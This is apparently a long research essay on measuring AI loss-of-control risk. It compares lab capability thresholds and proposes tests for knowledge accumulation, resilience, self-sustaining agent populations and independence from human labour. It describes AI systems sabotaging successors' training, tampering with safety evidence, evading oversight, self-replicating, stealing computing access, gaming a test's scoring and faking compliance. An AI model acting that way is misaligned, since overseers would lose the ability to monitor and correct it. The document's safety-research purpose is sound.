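OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model with High capability before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The April 2025 version applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on legal requirements.

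Self-improvement is the area closest to loss of control. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each researcher would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. According to The Decoder, OpenAI puts autonomous replication, deliberately underperforming on tests and bypassing safety mechanisms in separate research categories because it understands these risks less well or lacks good tests for them.

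The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two relevant thresholds. One concerns misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act independently and in secret. The systems must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

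Anthropic's other threshold concerns automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company would also treat the threshold as met if AI advanced two years' worth in one year and automation was a plausible cause. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, doubling the speed of progress would bring an 81-fold gain in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to do this, since research also needs experiments and chips.

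The policy defines what would count as dangerous more clearly than how to test for it. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether models have passed a threshold. Apart from its own plans, it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

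Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers both AI research and misalignment. The September 2025 version set two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. It reaches a separate level, for what Google calls instrumental reasoning, if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control.

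An April 2026 update to an announcement by Google DeepMind (2025) adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas alongside these critical ones. The same update merged the sections on misalignment and AI research, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The analysis is favourable to most of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

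*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety rules of a European Union code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company, rather than the code, has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached yet.

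The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, assesses the evidence for governments but doesn't set thresholds. It concluded in February that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The report came out five months before the Hugging Face incident, so it may be out of date on what groups of agents can do.

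### Which ingredients the thresholds cover

The table compares these thresholds with the five ingredients of human dominance. An ingredient is in the middle column if the threshold's text describes it, and in the last column if it would affect whether a model meets the threshold but isn't in the text. Some placements are debatable.

| Threshold or risk | Described in the text | Covered only through results |
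|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Individual intelligence | – |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Individual intelligence | Cumulative culture, social coordination, numbers |
| OpenAI: autonomous replication (research category) | Numbers, accumulated tools | Individual intelligence |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | Individual intelligence, accumulated tools | Social coordination |
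| Anthropic: automated research | Individual intelligence | Cumulative culture, social coordination, numbers |
| Google DeepMind: instrumental reasoning | Individual intelligence | – |
| Google DeepMind: automated research | Individual intelligence | Cumulative culture, social coordination, numbers |
| EU code: loss of control | Individual intelligence, social coordination, numbers, accumulated tools | Cumulative culture |

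Groups of agents fall under several of these thresholds. Anthropic's research threshold concerns replacing an entire research staff, which would presumably take many copies working together, and Google's refers to the work of a team. Both would still apply if a thousand agents could do the work together but one could not. The EU code goes further by listing AI systems that collude and systems that fail to coordinate as possible sources of risk.

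However, the research thresholds measure what a group of agents produces, not how well it coordinates. That makes sense if the main worry is fast AI progress, but the thresholds could miss a group that becomes good at organising itself for another purpose, as the agents on the message board did, while research continues at its usual speed. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems would be more likely to cover that case because it concerns sabotage and access.

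That threshold is also the one that depends most clearly on affordances. The same model could be below it in a sealed test environment and above it once a company lets it edit the code that trains the next model, so a capability test alone can't show whether a system has crossed it.

### Task time horizons

The best-known measure of what a single AI agent can do is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the estimated length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may itself take only minutes to finish a task that takes people an hour.

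The calculation assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If, for example, *h* were 40 hours and β were 1, the model would have an 80% chance on a 10-hour task but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks. This matters for loss of control because a system trying to avoid detection might not get a second attempt.

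*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

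Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this range. Outside it, the relationship was close to a straight line, so the same effect doesn't account for the more recent growth.

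A bigger question is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted the benchmark-based horizons from scores on another index instead of taking them directly from METR's tests. But it is believable that benchmarks give longer horizons than real work, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, which much real work lacks.

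### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower kind of judgement that matters for automating AI research. Models were given eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard.

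A model's main score depends on how much computing power it needs to match an expert. If the expert takes 20 hours to reach a result and the model takes 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

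But the quality of the models' final results has shown no such acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold if each improvement takes more computing power than the last. Suppose every extra point on a problem requires twice as much computing power. A researcher who is one point ahead of a rival then needs only half as much computing power to reach the rival's score, and one who is three points ahead needs only an eighth. Efficiency would therefore rise much faster than quality. The efficiency figure is the better guide to how quickly AI could speed up research when chips are scarce, but not to how much better its discoveries are.

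Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by how original they were. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts didn't invent any components either. Of their submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. A week with one chip is probably too short a time to invent a new component.

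Models did less well when the goal was vague. When the researchers hid the scoring method for four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the human experts never tried the vague versions. The best experts were more careful than the models about chance results. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

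*TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. METR's latest round came closer by asking models to design new evaluations for AI. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the measures of individual ability fairly consistently show that AI is near or above expert level where success is easy to check, and weaker where someone has to decide what success would be.

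### How many agents could run

Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing power, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power, because newer chips also serve models more efficiently. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines chip sales with an index of how well each kind of chip runs agents. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported nearly 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier.

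*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) converts such figures into a number of agents. It starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips companies can make. It then works out how many chips that memory would allow and multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Running day and night, agents using today's best models could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so this is roughly 33 million to 170 million agents at a time.

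With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. That wide range makes "the number of AI agents" an ambiguous measure, since a company can run more agents by using weaker ones. These estimates are also upper limits, because companies use many chips for training and slow data centre construction could leave others idle.

The collective brain theory suggests measuring something else as well, namely how many agents can learn from each other and how different they are.

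### Replication tests

Agents that could copy themselves onto computers outside their developer's control would gain both numbers and equipment. In 2025, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested the skills this would require with the *RepliBench* benchmark. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once more than half the time in 15 of 20 task groups, but in only nine of 20 on their hardest versions. Models could rent computing power and copy model files protected by simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running for long. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat.

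Those results are old by the standards of the field, and current models are much more capable. The test also measured each step separately, but a system has to complete all of them in sequence. If there were five steps and a model succeeded at each 80% of the time, it would complete the whole sequence only about a third of the time. A test of skills alone also can't show how often a defender would notice in time.

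### What a measure of capability should capture

All these tests take time to build, and they keep becoming too easy for new models. Last month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using a simpler measure, pretraining loss, as part of a limit on AI development. Companies would agree not to cross the common limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Of the measures here, loss comes closest to measuring inherited culture, because it reflects how well a model has absorbed what people have written.

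Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises some of the evidence, using Anthropic's capability index:

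| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores 12 points below o3. In terms of the ingredients, these models inherited similar amounts of human knowledge but differed greatly in how well they could use it.

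Kaplan also objects that if companies had to keep loss within a limit, they could change a model's measured loss by adjusting how they train or test it. They would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of manipulating the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

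Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Companies could also keep finding better algorithms while the loss limit was in force, then advance quickly once it ended. They still support the proposal because a flawed limit could buy time, and they expect companies could improve it later. This reasonably supports using loss as one limit among several, but only weakly supports using it alone.

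Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is similar to the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, a doubling of the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That is just short of a doubling, but index points are not equivalent to the gains in computing power and efficiency that the policy uses as its example. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence.

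Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic has since offered to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power. Figures on oversight and computing power would reveal affordances that a test of the model can't, such as how many agents work without anyone watching them.

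## Capability thresholds that follow from the human case

Most current tests examine one AI system at a time, but people came to dominate other animals largely by sharing knowledge and working together. The human case suggests measuring five things: whether AI systems can add to knowledge as well as use it, whether they can keep accumulating it without human input, whether groups of them keep working after losing members, whether they can pay to run their own copies, and whether they still need people to supply power, make chips and repair machines. Any exact threshold is a judgement, because nobody knows where the human thresholds lay.

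### Extending knowledge

Copying improves a technique only up to a point, after which somebody has to try something new. Apes raised among people don't reach that point, so some minimum level of individual ability seems necessary.

An AI system would reach the equivalent point when it could add to knowledge in fields where no quick test shows who is right. Software can check a mathematical proof, but not a theory of inflation or a plan for a new hospital. Evaluators could give a system a whole field, let it choose its own questions, and ask outside specialists a year later which of its results they were using. It would cross the threshold if it succeeded repeatedly in several unrelated fields without a person choosing the questions or picking out the good answers.

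False alarms are most likely when something other than the AI system picks out the good answers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. With that many attempts, a reliable checker can replace much of the judgement the agents would otherwise need. A system can also seem original when it has only found an old result in an obscure paper.

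We have medium confidence that this threshold matters for loss of control. Like Grace's Stone Age genius, a brilliant system with no tools, money or colleagues would have little power.

### Accumulating knowledge without people

Cumulative culture is the best single explanation of what set humans apart, so we have high confidence in this threshold. Humans crossed it long before they became dominant, but AI systems could go from crossing it to dominance much faster because they start with human knowledge.

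To test for this threshold, researchers could leave a group of agents alone for months with a fixed model, a fixed amount of computing power and a steady supply of new problems. They would periodically replace every agent with a fresh copy that could read only the archive left by earlier agents. Other copies would get the same problems without the archive. If the copies with the archive outperformed the others by a growing margin over, say, ten replacements, and no person had chosen what to keep in it, the group would have crossed the threshold.

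A growing archive isn't enough, because the agents in the TerraLingua simulation built on each other's notes, but the notes didn't clearly help them survive. Rising scores aren't enough either. Scores can rise because agents are closing in on the best answer to a fixed task, as the homing pigeons did, or because a grading program that people wrote is selecting the good ideas.

#### Thresholds for AI research

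Accumulation matters most in AI research, where what agents learn can produce better agents. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds for such research after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A company crosses the lower one when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

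Agents cross the higher threshold if they could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with general technical skills and using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. An agent has catastrophic capabilities if it can kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions.

The lower threshold measures how useful AI is, not whether it could operate without people. A laboratory would probably be hurt more by losing electricity than by losing half its staff, but electricity doesn't do research. Ajeya Cotra of METR makes a similar point in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, where she writes that crop yields would collapse without tractors, even though tractors need people to operate them.

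Cotra therefore asks what would happen if the humans disappeared, and proposes three milestones. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can make any progress without humans, "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed up progress. Computer chess has passed supremacy, since a human partner now only makes the computer play worse.

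Adequacy is the closest of the three to unaided accumulation. Cotra thinks that AI agents haven't reached it in AI research and would get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't be very surprised to be wrong. Companies have little reason to find out, because nobody would hand over a research programme to agents that could barely run it. A company could check cheaply by running a trial with a small share of its computing power.

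*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how researchers spend their time, how much research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert oversight. Companies publish some relevant figures. OpenAI, for example, has reported how often people had to step in, by length of task. A rate near zero on tasks lasting months would be a strong sign that agents were close to working alone.

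But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what value of these metrics would trigger limits, and it proposes comprehension audits as a more definite test. Anthropic's policy does set a threshold at the point where AI could replace its whole research staff, but concern about oversight should start earlier.

### An illustrative model of retention

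A simple model shows how forgetting, population size and sharing affect accumulation. Its parameter values are invented, so it can't predict when real agents will cross the threshold.

Suppose a group of agents keeps a share *r* of its knowledge from one period to the next. Each of its *n* agents makes discoveries equal to a share *q* of existing knowledge, and the others adopt a share *s* of those discoveries. Then:

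knowledge next period = knowledge now × (*r* + *nqs*)

Knowledge grows when *r* + *nqs* > 1, so the group needs more than (1 − *r*)/(*qs*) agents. The table uses *q* = 0.001, so each agent makes discoveries equal to 0.1% of what the group already knows.

| Share retained (*r*) | Agents needed if others adopt half of discoveries | Agents needed if others adopt a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | More than 200 | More than 1,000 |
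| 0.99 | More than 20 | More than 100 |
| 0.999 | More than 2 | More than 10 |

Cutting the loss from 10% to 1% helps as much as having ten times as many agents. Computers store text almost perfectly, so a small group of AI agents might be enough. It may be harder to get agents to find and use what others have stored.

The model leaves out a lot, including experiments, chips and electricity. Copies of one AI model may keep making the same discoveries, and if half the discoveries are duplicates, the group needs twice as many agents. Agents can also adopt mistakes. A larger group may preserve knowledge better but also produce more notes than anyone can read, so *r* and *s* would change with *n*.

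The most important omission is that discoveries may get harder. If each agent adds a fixed amount *a* per period instead of a fixed share, knowledge levels off at *nas*/(1 − *r*). Better retention still raises that limit.

Progress could also speed up, because better algorithms let the same chips run more agents. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says much depends on whether doubling the research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of algorithms. If it does, each doubling of AI researchers makes the next possible until something else runs short. Estimates from past research are consistent with either answer.

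### Groups that survive losing members

Pizarro paralysed the Inca Empire by capturing its emperor, and the Polar Inuit lost the kayak when an epidemic killed the people who knew how to build it. To be resilient, a group has to be able to replace whoever organises its work and preserve what its members know.

Evaluators could test this by stopping some agents partway through a long project. In one run they would stop a random tenth, and in another the tenth that exchanged the most messages. They would compare the group's output with what a group of the remaining size normally produces. If output returned to that level even after the group lost its coordinators, and no person had reassigned the work, the group would have crossed the threshold. The Hugging Face incident included an accidental version of this test, but the result was unclear.

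Agents that never depended on each other would pass easily, which would be a false alarm. Scheduling software might also cause one by restarting agents' unfinished jobs. Copies of one model may reinvent a lost convention because they all learned about it in training, which shows more about the model than about the group.

Even a resilient group can have a single point of failure. Lo and Zhao stress that agents with the same model, chips or power supply can all fail together. A developer could therefore stop a whole group by withdrawing the model its agents share, if it controlled every copy. Crossing this threshold would mainly make partial shutdowns less effective. Confidence is medium because much of the human evidence comes from a few conquests.

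### Numbers that agents sustain themselves

Chickens outnumber people but have no power, because people decide how many chickens there are. Companies likewise choose how many AI agents to run. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat them if the systems came to have greater numbers and resources and coordinated against humans. The example of chickens suggests that control of resources matters more than numbers.

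A useful measure is how much computing power agents obtain for each unit they use, whether by earning money, persuading people or stealing. If a copy of an agent costs $100 a month to run and brings in $120 that it can spend on computing, it can pay for 1.2 copies. Agents would cross the threshold if this ratio stayed above 1 for several months while people were trying to shut them down.

Lo and Zhao's model shows why the shutdowns matter. A group of AI copies that gets no help from people grows in the long run if this quantity is above zero:

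growth per cycle = *p* ln *h* + (1 − *p*) ln *m*

Here *p* is the chance of a shock, such as a coordinated shutdown, in each cycle of training and use. Each copy leaves *h* copies on average after a shock and *m* after a normal cycle. In one of their examples, *p* is 5% and *m* is 1.5. If *h* is 0.5, growth is 0.35, so the population multiplies by about 1.4 per cycle. If only three copies in 10,000 remain after a shock, growth is −0.02 and the population slowly shrinks. Rare shutdowns can therefore contain a fast-growing population only if they remove almost every copy.

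An agent that earns money for a company is a false alarm as long as the company decides how to spend the money. An agent running on free credits or on stolen access that the provider soon cancels is also a false alarm. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reasonably lists unauthorised resource acquisition among seven warning signs, but a single theft doesn't show that a population of agents can sustain itself. Confidence in this threshold is medium because the evidence that larger populations helped early humans is mixed.

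### Independence from human labour

AI systems still need people for nearly everything physical. AI Impacts estimates that the chips these systems run on last about five to seven years. Replacing the chips takes a lot of knowledge that exists only in workers' heads.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and equipment that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and repair the robots that did this work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra puts the chance of such a population within ten years at more than 50%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and some chance that it never happens.

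Lee is pessimistic partly because delivery robots and driverless cars have spread much more slowly than expected. A robot also has to be cheap and easy to repair, and Lee doubts that current robot hands come close to human ones. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

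Cotra replies that companies would by then have trained AI systems on the most valuable of those jobs, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. The Chinese steel plants that received machines but no training are evidence for Lee's view of tacit knowledge, though their workers couldn't instantly copy a skill once one of them had learned it. Both forecasts are little more than informed guesses.

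The number of people an AI population needs is a better measure than a yes-or-no test. Cotra guesses that the number is tens of millions today and wants researchers to map the whole supply chain to measure it. If the number fell to thousands, an AI system might need only a small group of coerced or willing helpers. That would be a sensible threshold for loss of control, because waiting until the number reached zero would be too late. Lee doubts that thousands could be enough, since somebody has to be at each mine, telephone pole and crawl space where a robot gets stuck.

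A factory whose only worker brings the parts is a likely false alarm. Robot sales are another, because makers already produce thousands of humanoid robots that aren't very useful yet. A large stock of spare chips could also make a system look independent for several years. We are highly confident that crossing this threshold would make a loss of control much harder to reverse.

#### When dependence stops protecting people

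Dependence may protect people less than it seems to. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI copies either use some of their resources to help people or use everything to make more copies. After a shock, people prefer to restore the copies that helped. Selection can therefore favour helping, even though it leaves fewer resources for copying in normal times.

This incentive can disappear long before AI is fully independent. It is gone once the ratio of AI's ability to restore copies to people's ability to restore them reaches *p*/((1 − *p*)*c*), where *p* is the chance of a shock and *c* is the cost of helping. If the chance of a shock is 2% and the cost is 10%, the incentive disappears at a ratio of about 0.2, even if people always recognise which copies helped. In the model, the human population can't shrink towards zero if AI can't restore itself, because AI declines along with the people who repair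 it. But people could survive without being in control. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

They also model the opposite problem, people's dependence on AI. Suppose people who keep the ability to manage without AI have a fraction *c* fewer offspring in a normal generation, but only they reproduce when AI fails. If AI fails with probability *p* per human generation, selection favours keeping the ability *p*/*c* of the time. With a 12% chance of failure and 30% fewer offspring, that is 40% of the time. If AI fails half as often, it falls to 20%.

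People can change their habits without generations of natural selection, so biology is a poor guide to timing. But companies face the same trade-off every year, since keeping trained staff as a backup costs money and an AI that seldom fails makes those staff look unnecessary. Governments could measure the effect by regularly switching off AI in a hospital or payment system, with safeguards in place, and recording how much still works.

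### Ranking the thresholds

In the table, 1 means most important for loss of control or earliest to give a warning. Confidence refers to the claim that crossing the threshold would matter.

| Threshold | Importance | Earliness of warning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending knowledge | 5 | 1 | Medium |
| Accumulating without people | 3 | 3 | High |
| Groups that survive losing members | 4 | 2 | Medium |
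| Numbers that agents sustain | 1 | 4 | Medium |
| Independence from human labour | 2 | 5 | High |

The most important threshold is the point at which AI agents can sustain their own numbers, because people would then have to struggle to shut them down and could not simply decide to. Full independence from people would make the situation harder to reverse, but people could lose control well before that. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in charge while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

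The most important thresholds give the least warning, so the best one to start testing for is probably accumulation, the ability of agents to build on each other's work. The human evidence for it is strong, and a company could run the test with agents it already has. But accumulation won't necessarily give the earliest warning, because agents that are good at hacking could obtain their own computing power before they were good at accumulation.

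### Problems with drawing lines

One very capable system might not need a society. In the retention model, a lone system's knowledge grows whenever *r* + *q* is above 1, meaning that it discovers more than it forgets. A system with nearly perfect storage might meet this condition easily. The human case can't rule this out, because people die and none has had such a memory. The test for resilient groups would miss a lone system, but the other four tests would still work. A lone system would also be easier to switch off than a group, at least until it copied itself.

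Humans and AI might also cross a threshold together, just as the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans took a city that neither had taken alone. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory direct a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and did as they were told, a decade or more before robots could replace them. A test that removed every person would show that this AI depended on them completely. Evaluators would learn more by asking whose refusal could stop it, because if it could always find someone else to do the job, its workers wouldn't be in control. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with this.

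Smooth growth makes every threshold hard to detect. In the retention model with *r* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, 21 agents accumulate knowledge and 19 lose it, but the larger group would take about 1,400 periods to double its knowledge and the smaller group about as long to halve it, so an observer would see almost no difference. With 200 agents, knowledge doubles in about eight periods, so the change becomes obvious only well past the threshold.

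Companies can still act on a somewhat arbitrary threshold if they set it early enough. Clymer and colleagues describe their own thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years. A company that needs two years to prepare would have to start when its models could complete tasks about a hundredth of the dangerous length.

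### Losing control by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control without AI seeking power or suddenly becoming more capable. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also need people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need has done more to keep them serving people than we notice, because it has always been there. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century.

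If AI did the work more cheaply than people, companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to those that didn't. People would earn a smaller share of income and have less influence over what the economy produced. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could spend some of their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

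Attempts to fix one part can weaken another. If the state supported everyone with payments, for example, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but stop influencing events, from a worse one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

Farm horses are a rough precedent, since farmers largely stopped keeping them once they had tractors. But unlike people, horses couldn't vote, strike or anticipate being replaced.

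Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*: the feedback loops in Kulveit and colleagues' account all make things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of losing influence could cause political conflict long before AI had taken much of it. The people of Tenochtitlan, for example, turned against their captive emperor within months. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that countries that held back could fall behind those that didn't.

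There is little direct evidence either way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied many real conversations with AI assistants. Some assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seemed to follow word for word, and some users treated the AI as an authority. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, for unknown reasons. These findings concern individuals, so they are weak evidence about what will happen to economies or states.

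Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. They don't specify where the tipping points are. A high number on any of these measures wouldn't prove that people had lost control. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control of lower-level decisions while keeping control of higher-level ones. For example, a board that lets AI choose suppliers can still overrule it.

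*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a clearer criterion: disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Governments could therefore track how long it would take to return an important job from AI to people, and whether anyone still had the skills and legal power to do it. None of the five thresholds measures this directly, although the switch-off tests would help.

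### Capability without conflicting goals

AI systems could cross all five thresholds without people losing control, as long as the systems still accepted correction. A RAND researcher writing in Scientific American says that to wipe out humanity, an AI would need that objective and three capabilities: control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people.

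Losing control of AI systems requires much less hostility than extinction does. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a test was scored. In Lo and Zhao's model, the copies don't need to plan or want anything, because those that leave more copies become more common. Loss of control still requires some conflict between what AI systems do and what people want, so evaluators need to test separately whether systems stop when told to, especially when stopping means failing at their task.

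Such tests can backfire if people punish failure too harshly. Lo and Zhao consider penalties that reduce how many copies a misbehaving system leaves, when one judgement in ten is wrong. In their example, penalties of between about 12% and 56% favour systems that really comply. Weaker penalties don't make compliance worthwhile. Stronger ones favour systems that spend resources on looking compliant, because honest systems are sometimes punished by mistake and the pretenders never are.
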